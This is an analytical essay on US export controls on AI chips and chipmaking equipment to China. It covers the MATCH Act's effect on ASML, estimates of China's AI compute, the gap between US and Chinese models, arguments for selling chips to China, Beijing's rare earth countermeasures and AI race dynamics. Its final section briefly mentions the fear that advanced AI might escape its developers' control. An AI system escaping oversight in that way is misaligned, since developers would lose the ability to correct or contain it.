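American toolmakers have a commercial argument for the bill. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA lose sales in China to foreign rivals that face looser rules, and a common standard would remove that disadvantage. The US government also has the means to enforce such a standard, because ASML makes its light sources in San Diego.

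The MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to the Dutch technology site IO+ (*ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). That would be nearly all of ASML's business in China, which now provides about a fifth of its revenue. The Dutch government's main objection is that it should decide for itself what Dutch companies export, and members of parliament have backed it. Foreign trade minister Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on December 9 and 10 to argue against the bill, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should settle such controls through consultation (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

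Japan has a similar commercial interest. Tokyo Electron earned around 40 percent of its revenue in China in the year to March 2025, and IO+ lists it with Canon and Nikon among the companies the bill could affect. Nikon is the only other maker of immersion machines, so the bill's sponsors need Japan's cooperation as well as the Netherlands'. Japan's 2023 license requirement doesn't single out China, so Japanese officials can approve sales there.

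On December 8, IO+ reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the act was too broad and might be delayed until 2027. House Republicans included a weaker version in the defense bill they published that same day. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that this version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today. That could amount to a ban on an ASML machine with a light source from San Diego. Congress can still change or drop the provision before it passes the bill.

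## How much computing power China has and the effect on its AI models

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies probably had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power, around a fifth of what the United States had. More than a third of it was in rented data centers abroad. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, but this doesn't show that the chip controls have failed, because AI is growing so fast that even a severe shortage of chips delays a country by months rather than years.

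### What the unit counts

ChinaTalk converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. An A100 counts as 0.32, an H20 as 0.15 and Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.77.

Like TPP, the H100-equivalent ignores memory. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. If the unit measured memory bandwidth instead, they would count as nearly 1.8 million. The totals below are therefore a fair guide to how much China can train, but they understate how many users it can serve. They also assume that chips perform as their manufacturers specify, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well Huawei's chips and software do so.

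### Adding up the five sources

Nvidia and AMD sold China some of its chips before BIS restricted each model. These sales are the most reliable part of the count because both companies publish their accounts.

| Chip | Number sold to China | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 35,500 | 22,000 |

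They add up to about 460,000 H100-equivalents, and the H20 accounts for nearly half.

*Licensed imports.* Known sales under US licenses add very little to China's computing power. Nvidia sold $50 million of H20s in autumn 2025, which at $12,000 each would be about 4,000 chips, or 600 H100-equivalents. Some of the AMD chips in the table may also have been sold under licenses. ChinaTalk leaves out the H200 because nobody has confirmed any deliveries. Each H200 would count as one H100, so 460,000 of them would double China's legal purchases.

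ChinaTalk's central estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 452,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 660,000 in Epoch AI's. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a newer and much higher figure, reporting that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be about 1.1 million chips if they were all H100s, or equivalent to around 2 million H100s if they were all Blackwells. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells its data to subscribers, so outsiders can't check most of it. It probably also includes chips that arrived in 2026. Even so, ChinaTalk's estimate now looks low.

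*Chinese-designed chips.* Chinese designers had supplied about 904,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei accounted for 701,000, from 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, and Alibaba was second with about 70,000. Huawei's chips needed about 1.9 million dies, which could all have come from TSMC in Taiwan, since Huawei allegedly obtained two to three million dies from it.

ChinaTalk's central estimate is that China rents the equivalent of 1.03 million H100s abroad, which is the largest of the five figures and the least certain. It is based on known projects, above all Oracle and ByteDance's cluster in Johor, plus an allowance for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use the rented chips for large training runs. Its reason is the delay in sending signals over long distances, which hardly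 matters for training. One of its readers suggested a better reason for doubt, that China restricts the export of its users' data.

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought before the bans | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Licensed imports | Close to zero | Included above |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese-made | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
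| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk got its range for the total by adding up the low figures and adding up the high ones. The result is too wide for a 90 percent range unless the errors all go in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the range is closer to 2.2 to 4 million. Using Epoch's smuggling estimate would raise the central figure to about 3 million.

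### Two checks on the total

In ChinaTalk's second article, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much computing power Chinese companies need to train their models and serve their users. He also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers worked independently and compared notes afterward, but Corvino called his method the less precise one and said it involved a good deal of guesswork. The close agreement between two rough estimates is probably partly luck.

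A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration reportedly put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China add up to a similar total, 1.8 million. But *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official figure of 788,000 petaflops for June 2025. China is unlikely to have doubled its stock in six months, so the two official figures may not cover the same things.

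The total has grown since then. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026, at an average price of around $400,000 per server. That would be about 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips, which would add about 550,000 H100-equivalents if they are Blackwells. In a paper for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, Feith cites an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or another 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. If rented capacity stayed at about a million, China would have had around 3.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

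### Comparison with the United States

Companies worldwide had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's analysis of customs records, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

The ratio of American to Chinese computing power depends on whether the chips that Chinese companies rent count as China's. If the United States had 72 percent of the 20 million, or 14.4 million, it had about five times as much as China with the rented chips included in China's total and eight times as much without them. American cloud companies own some of the rented chips, so the same chips can be counted in both countries' totals.

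Google alone may have more computing power than all of China. In 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, had as much computing power as almost 4 million H100s, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, shipped the equivalent of another 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

The difference between individual data centers is greater still. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that cost $6.4 billion and holds Ascend chips equivalent to an estimated 81,000 H100s. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the United States. Colossus 2 must therefore have the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, roughly 40 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China.

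The ratio could rise or fall a great deal by 2030. Rhodium Group modeled two policies, comparing the chips installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms:

- The United States makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent from American cloud giants. The ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls to 3 or 5 by 2030, depending on how many chips China can make.
- The United States strictly enforces its controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. The ratio in 2027 doubles from 6 to 12. By 2030 it is 17 if Chinese production goes badly and 5 if it goes well.

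Even under strict controls, much depends on Chinese chip factories, as the range within the second scenario shows. If the remote access rule works, China could lose access to most of its rented chips within about a year. In October 2026, a month before that rule, the Russian technology site ServerNews cited a forecast that China's rented capacity would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

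### How far behind the models are

Researchers usually express the gap between models in months. If a Chinese model scores 60 on a test in December and an American model first scored 60 in September, the Chinese model is three months behind.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot, is the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Raschka used scores from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that combines tests of several skills into one index.

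Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) covers only cybersecurity and reports a larger gap. Timing may explain part of the difference, since a single new release can change either figure by months. Another part probably comes from how models learn different skills. Labs can teach many of the skills in a general index with public data or with answers from other companies' models. Breaking into a computer system takes a long series of steps, which models learn largely by trial and error, and that uses a lot of computing power. American labs also make their models refuse many cybersecurity requests, so rivals have fewer answers to copy.

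Raschka's figure covers only models that the public can use. American labs sometimes hold back their best models, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos only to selected organizations. The gap between what American and Chinese labs can do is therefore probably wider than three months.

Other estimates are closer to Epoch's. In written testimony to Congress, Mahmood cited Epoch's January 2026 finding that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023. The writer Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months.

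The gap looks smallest on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by CryptoRank. Under the usual rating formula, that means people prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. In May 2023 the lead was more than 300 points, which means a preference rate of about 85 percent. But people who ask everyday questions may not notice which model is better at tasks that take a whole day.

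### Signs of shortage in Chinese labs

Chinese AI leaders have complained for years about their limited access to chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. A month later Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said OpenAI could devote a massive amount of computing power to research, while his team used most of its own just to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

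These companies describe the chip shortage in similar terms, even though they had reasons to hide it from customers and investors. That makes their accounts more credible, although a shortage also gives them an excuse for being second.

Chinese labs have also had to limit sales. In February 2025, after its R1 model became popular worldwide, DeepSeek stopped letting developers buy more credit for several weeks because it was short of servers. Z.AI, a Beijing lab, cut daily sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their previous level in January 2026 because it couldn't keep up with demand. These limits are weaker evidence of a computing shortage, since American labs with far more chips also limit their users at busy times.

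Release delays are stronger evidence of the effect on Chinese models. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Z.AI missed that date and that the remote access rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas chips. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Moonshot prefers overseas providers when it rents chips, and that its next model, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027.

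Moonshot's estimate is plausible. If about half of its training capacity is abroad, a training run of the same size would take twice as long without that half. But this forecast applies only if Moonshot loses all of those chips, and BIS could still grant licenses.

The chip rule came as OpenAI and Anthropic were getting better at blocking distillation of their models, a method Chinese labs have partly relied on. One of The Business Times' sources said these safeguards contributed to Z.AI's delay. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* likewise describes pressure from both the government and American rivals. The rule took effect only on November 19, so it can't explain why GLM-5.5 was late in the first place.

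Some recent results suggest that the shortage is manageable. Z.AI says GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model it released in late November, matches models three or four times its size. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. If Meituan is right, Chinese chips can handle large training runs, which had been in doubt since DeepSeek reportedly failed with Huawei's chips.

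### Why a small gap doesn't show that the controls failed

*Fast growth.* Suppose Chinese labs use the same methods as American ones but always have a seventh of the computing power. They will reach any given level of capability later, but the delay depends on how fast computing power and methods improve:

delay in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

"Effective compute" combines the growth in chips with better methods that get more out of each chip. In recent years, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and better methods have cut the amount needed for a given result to about a third each year, so effective compute has grown about twelvefold a year. The table also shows a slower rate of sixfold a year.

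| Compute ratio | Delay at twelvefold growth | Delay at sixfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 months | 7 months |
| 7 | 9 months | 13 months |
| 12 | 12 months | 17 months |
| 17 | 14 months | 19 months |

Even a sevenfold disadvantage delays the labs by only nine months at the faster rate, which is at the top of the published estimates. A twelvefold disadvantage adds only about three more months. The formula is crude because it assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, but it shows that a gap of a few months is compatible with a severe shortage of chips.

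Raschka found a gap of three months, which is shorter than the formula predicts. At twelvefold annual growth, a three-month gap corresponds to a ratio of only about 1.9, so something not reflected in the national totals must be helping Chinese labs.

Individual labs build AI models, and no American lab has all the chips in the United States. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses this point to explain its forecast that China will be only three to six months behind with a fifth of the computing power. It estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. Epoch AI likewise finds that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading labs. China could narrow the gap without getting more chips by giving one lab a larger share of those it has.

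Chinese labs have also found ways to get more out of the chips they have, as DeepSeek did when it worked around the slow connections between H800 chips. The chip shortage probably encouraged such improvements, and some people argue that the controls therefore backfired. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American labs can use them too, and they have many more chips.

A lab that trains its model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, gets some of the benefit of the other lab's computing power. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that distillation explains why the best Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind since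 early 2025. It says the American lead might otherwise be far larger than seven months.

A steady gap is weak evidence of copying, because the formula gives a constant gap even without copying if the compute ratio stays constant and both sides grow at the same rate. The delay to GLM-5.5 is better evidence, since a lab that no longer depended on American models' answers wouldn't have to wait for them. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in blaming copying for their rivals' success. To the extent that they are right, though, the small gap reflects weak protection of American models and is little evidence of how well the chip controls work.

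AI companies typically use a generation of chips to train leading models for roughly four years, according to the Institute for Progress. Chinese labs bought H800s legally until October 2023, so those chips could remain useful until about 2027, and the full effect of the 2023 rule would only be appearing now. Chinese labs could also train models on rented chips until November 2026, and the results are not evidence of what the labs could do without renting.

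Training a model and running it for millions of users are separate jobs, and most tests measure only how good the model's answers are. A lab with few chips can put most of them into one training run and produce a model that scores well, but it then has few left for experiments or customers. This fits Lin's complaint. Such a shortage would reduce Chinese companies' revenue before it lowered their models' scores.

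Publishing a model's parameters gets around part of this problem, because anyone can then run the model. A company in Brazil, for example, can run Kimi on chips that Moonshot neither owns nor rents. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick 2026) points out that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. The number of people using Chinese models is therefore a poor measure of how many chips Chinese labs have.

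The effect of the controls is the difference between today's Chinese models and the ones Chinese labs would have built without the controls, which nobody can observe. There is also no useful baseline from earlier years, because measurements of the gap between US and Chinese models go back only to 2023, after the controls began.

Even without the controls, Chinese labs would have had fewer chips than American ones, because they have less money. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings, a US think tank. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But the controls cause some of that difference, because a lab that is short of chips can't serve more customers.

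In November 2023 Nvidia said that China and the other destinations newly covered by the rules had been providing 20 to 25 percent of its data center revenue. China's share of AI computing power since 2022 has been about 10 percent. If it would otherwise have been around 20 percent, as Nvidia's figures suggest it might, the controls have roughly halved China's computing power. According to the formula, that would put Chinese models only three to five months further behind. Published estimates of the gap range from three to nine months, a spread larger than this effect.

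## Whether the controls serve US aims

Holding Chinese AI back by a few months is a success only if that is the purpose of the controls, and American officials disagree about the purpose. Some want to deny China computing power, while others want to sell it older chips so that it keeps using American technology, or to trade the controls for concessions. Chinese officials regard the controls as an attempt to hold their country down.

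### What each side wants

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that the chip controls are the only US policy capable of slowing China's AI progress, because chips are the most important input and China can't make nearly enough of them. Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), said China is already strong in engineering and electricity generation, so American chips could be "possibly decisive in the AI race". Denying China these chips has support in both parties. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying the door to China "must be slammed shut", and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accusing Huang of putting profit ahead of national security.

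*Dependence.* Huang argues that a ban gives Huawei a protected home market to grow in, and that America is stronger when its companies compete. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, told The Daily Wire in *Will President Trump Sell Advanced AI Chips to China* that the winner of a technology race is whoever has "the biggest ecosystem", meaning the most developers and applications, though he would still have withheld the best chips. Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global* describes the resulting plan, under which licenses would keep approved Chinese buyers about 18 months behind the state of the art and "hooked" on American products.

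President Trump has often treated the controls as something to bargain with. When he announced the H200 sales, he wrote that "President Xi responded positively!" and that the United States would get 25 percent, according to the text reprinted in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular* by the blogger thezvi. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2025 that the H20 had been "a negotiating chip" in talks with China.

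In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". In a July 2026 statement reported by Chow, the Chinese embassy told Washington to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". Beijing's account is self-serving, since China also shuts foreign companies out of its market, but it is partly accurate. The Biden administration said openly that it wanted the largest possible lead, and a country can't pursue that aim without holding its rival back.

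Even supporters of chip sales to China disagree about the terms. In *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), the Washington think tank ITIF supported the sales but wanted American negotiators to seek access to the Chinese market and stop demanding a cut of the revenue.

### The dependence argument

The case for selling to China rests on five claims:

1. Chinese companies want American chips, and Beijing will let them buy enough to matter.
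2. Developers who use the chips become tied to Nvidia's software.
3. The sales take customers and money from Huawei, so Chinese chips improve more slowly.
4. The United States can later make use of China's dependence.
5. These benefits outweigh the computing power that China gains.

Selling chips to China also depends on whether Beijing allows it. Chinese companies want the chips, but *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* describes how China barred its major technology companies from buying Nvidia's chips in September 2025. Three months later David Sacks, the White House AI czar, said Washington had hoped to "take market share away from Huawei" by selling less advanced chips, and that the Chinese government had figured this out (Asianet Newsable's *White House AI czar sounds alarm on Nvidia as China rejects H200*).

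Wang and Delach report in *Acceleration or Autonomy?* that Beijing later allowed some H200 imports, authorizing 400,000 for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and considered requiring buyers to take a quota of Chinese chips with every order. Sales stayed small at first. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, H200s for China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, and Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the chips it had licenses for, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

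In the next quarter Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation. It then stopped shipping them without explaining why (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). At around $30,000 per chip, those sales would amount to about 80,000 chips, a fifth of what Beijing had authorized. Shipments require the agreement of the US government, the Chinese government and the chipmaker, and since 2025 the three have rarely agreed for long.

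The software part of the argument is the best supported. ITIF points out that moving from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN causes costly delays, so developers who have switched once may not want to switch back. Wang and Delach cite a similar view from China. A July 2025 interview in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, warned that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in customers.

CNAS (2025) replies that a chip is a one-off purchase that runs whatever code its owner chooses. Chinese companies can use American chips today and add their own software as it matures. The American lab Anthropic has shown that this is possible, since it began on Nvidia's chips and now also uses chips from Google and Amazon. Chinese developers are working on it too, and an open-source project already supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro model on several Huawei systems (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China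 advances domestic alternatives*). But running a finished model on new hardware is much easier than training one, so reliance on CUDA will probably last longer for training.

Chinese developers can also depend on CUDA without having chips in China. An engineer in Hangzhou who rents Blackwells in Johor writes the same code as one who uses H200s on site. If the aim were to keep Chinese developers on American software, renting would be a good way to do it, because the operator keeps the chips and can end the contract. The November 2026 rule restricted these rentals, which the administration could have cut off later, even though it has allowed some sales of chips that it can't take back.

 

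*Huawei's growth.* The Institute for Security and Technology finds that sales under the H200 policy help Chinese AI firms in the short term, but that the policy "does not appear to be altering China’s push to indigenize its AI ...". The earlier record supports this. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, and Wang and Delach put the government's current subsidies for the industry at as much as $70 billion. Huawei increased its output of Ascend chips in 2024, while Chinese companies were freely buying H20s.

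Imports might not hurt Huawei much, because it can sell nearly every chip it makes. A shortage of good dies and high-bandwidth memory limits its output. An H200 sold to Alibaba then adds to the Ascend chips Alibaba buys rather than replacing them. This could change if Chinese factories caught up with demand.

Some officials told Semafor that Beijing's limits on H200 imports prove that the chips threaten Chinese ones. They may be right, but the plan still doesn't work, because Beijing can keep imports too low to hurt Chinese chipmakers.

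Kumar (2025), in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, says the controls pushed China to build its own AI hardware, and Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) predicts that bans will eventually weaken American leadership. The bans did give Chinese internet companies, which had preferred Nvidia whatever their government wanted, a commercial reason to pay for Huawei's chips and fix its software. But the controls on chipmaking equipment limit how much of this demand Huawei can meet, because Chinese factories lack the machines they need. Denying China AI chips therefore depends on the equipment controls remaining effective.

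The United States can use China's dependence on US chips by threatening to cut off supply. When it did this with the H20 chip in April 2025, it left Chinese companies that had built systems around it vulnerable. A commentary in China's Economic Daily, cited by Wang and Delach, argued that temporarily loosening the rules could not restore trust. Each threat gives Chinese buyers another reason to switch suppliers, so the tactic may work only once or twice.

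American chips also don't guarantee influence over what people run on them. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* notes that Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in 2025 as the most popular family of open models, and that many of Qwen's users are Western companies with American chips.

Huang told Congress that America must not repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G", the mobile network technology in which Huawei leads. The history doesn't fit his argument well. Huawei became the world's largest maker of telecom equipment years before Washington put it on the Entity List in 2019, and American companies were selling it parts the whole time. Those sales did not keep Huawei dependent enough to stop its rise. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* compares the case for selling chips with promises that business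 leaders made decades ago, before the United States lost its lead in other industries. That comparison also has a weakness, because American companies in those industries often moved factories and know-how to China, and a buyer learns much less from a finished chip.

ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* raises another argument for selling AI chips to China, that it would have more to lose from a war over Taiwan if it relied on chips from TSMC. This is hard to test. Beijing's claim to the island is much older than the AI industry, and a government prepared to accept the other losses from a war would probably accept this one.

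*What China gains.* The most certain effect of the sales is that China gains computing power, because the chips work as soon as they arrive. The roughly 80,000 chips sold in autumn 2026 provide about 3 percent as much computing power as Chinese companies had at the end of 2025. All 400,000 would provide about 14 percent. Both the benefits and the harm have been small so far because China has bought few of the chips.

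### Lost sales and the burden on other countries

Nvidia has lost a great deal of business in China. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, it sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips and had to give up another $2.5 billion in planned shipments, according to The Decoder. In October 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he values that market at $50 billion.

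The losses have hardly slowed Nvidia. It reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, and its forecast for the next quarter assumed no data center chip revenue from China. Demand elsewhere exceeds supply, so Nvidia can usually sell the chips China doesn't buy to other customers. *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says the controls are squeezing American research budgets. That isn't true of Nvidia, whose operating expenses, which include research, rose 54 percent over the same year. The losses could become serious if supply catches up with demand and Nvidia needs the Chinese market again. They are already more serious for American makers of chipmaking equipment, which depend more on Chinese customers.

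The controls burden companies in third countries, which didn't choose the policy. The editorial makes a better argument here. A computing system lasts for years, so a buyer who can't predict whether Washington will license spare parts or an expansion has a reason to look for another supplier. For now, few buyers can switch, because Huawei has hardly any chips to spare. A bank in Malaysia that wants a large AI system next year will probably still buy Nvidia's and accept the licensing.

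The dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia shows how quickly harm from the controls can spread. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was already on the Entity List, so the 50 percent affiliates rule of September 29, 2025 extended the restrictions to Nexperia. A day later, the Dutch government took powers over the company's decisions, citing mismanagement. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packages most of its chips. Cars need hundreds of these cheap chips, which have nothing to do with AI, and within weeks Honda had halted production at a plant in Mexico.

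### China's countermeasures

Beijing has answered the controls with measures against American companies and with limits on materials.

In May 2023, China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips made by the American company Micron. In December 2024, a week after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia over its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. The regulator announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid. The timing suggests the case was partly a bargaining tool. It was a weak one because US rules had already cut off much of Nvidia's business in China.

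China's limits on materials were more effective. It began requiring licenses for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, in August 2023, and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. China had an even stronger position in rare earths. It refines about 90 percent of the world's supply and makes most of the strong magnets used in car motors, missiles and chipmaking machines.

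### How rare earths changed US decisions in 2025

In April 2025, China responded to President Trump's new tariffs by requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Licenses came slowly, and in May Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week because it lacked magnets. The chip controls did not cause China's move, but the US made concessions on them to help end it.

Washington retaliated that month with measures that included the ban on chip design software. Under a truce reached in London in June, the United States lifted that ban and China agreed to speed up magnet licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that July's promise of H20 licenses was also part of the deal on magnets, although BIS had restricted the chip in April on national security grounds.

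The same thing happened more quickly in the autumn, when China answered the affiliates rule with rare earth controls modeled on American ones. A foreign factory would need Beijing's permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Officials would review applications case by case if the materials were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, but the two presidents suspended both sides' measures at their October summit. The White House said China had also agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies.

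The United States mostly got back what it had before, which was a supply of magnets and an end to China's retaliation against American measures. That is little to get in exchange for a security measure. But officials had little choice in the short run, because a shortage of magnets stops a factory within weeks, while a shortage of chips slows an AI lab over months or years. New mines and refineries outside China will take years to build.

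China's leverage also had limits. Before the summit, Trump said he might discuss Blackwell chips with Xi, but The Wall Street Journal reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other advisers talked him out of it. A year later, BIS issued the remote access rule the same week the presidents met, even though China still dominated rare earth refining.

When US officials trade export controls for other concessions, they weaken the security argument for those controls. The H20 chip was as dangerous in July as it was in April, and if it was never dangerous, Chinese officials have a better case that the purpose of restricting it was economic. The Dutch government is also less likely to accept losses at ASML for the sake of security if Washington may later lift the same restriction in exchange for magnets.

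### Whether a lead makes AI safer

Some people support the controls mainly because they fear advanced AI itself. It might escape its developers' control or help someone build a biological weapon. Testing it and making it safe takes time, and developers may feel they don't have enough if a rival is close behind.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a two-year lead could allow for caution that a two-month lead would not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that denying chips to autocracies gives democracies a buffer they can use to build AI more carefully. In July 2026 he said, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China," according to EconoTimes. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it has a commercial interest in this policy, as Nvidia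 has in the opposite one.

Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race* (2025) that trying to contain China increases the danger, and that the two countries should cooperate on AI's risks. A government that believes its rival wants to keep it permanently behind may tell its labs to hurry and has less reason to trust an agreement.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model that includes both effects. Two teams race to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The leader starts with an advantage Δ in capability. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind the other's victory, to 1, where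 it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know these numbers. The team behind can overtake only by cutting its safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of a good outcome. If it accepts second place, the outcome is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. It will stay behind as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), so the safest level the leader can afford, up to a maximum of 1, is:

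*s* = Δ ÷ *e*

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the chance of avoiding disaster is 50 percent. If export controls raise the lead to 0.3 and enmity to 0.5, the chance rises to 60 percent. If they raise the lead to 0.3 but enmity to 0.8, it falls to about 38 percent. Nobody can measure these quantities for real countries, but in terms of the formula, the two camps disagree about whether the controls increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

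The model treats each side as one team, but the United States has several leading labs that race each other. If OpenAI is only weeks ahead of Google, a six-month lead over China gives neither company time to slow down. The government would have to make all the labs slow down together. A lead over China would make a law requiring this easier to pass, because lawmakers would worry less about losing the race, but the lead does nothing for safety if the labs use it to compete with each other.

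The controls have not prevented every agreement between the US and China. At the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to give up anything it wanted to reach that agreement. China would have to give up much more to accept a limit on training powerful models, especially if the limit would preserve an American lead.

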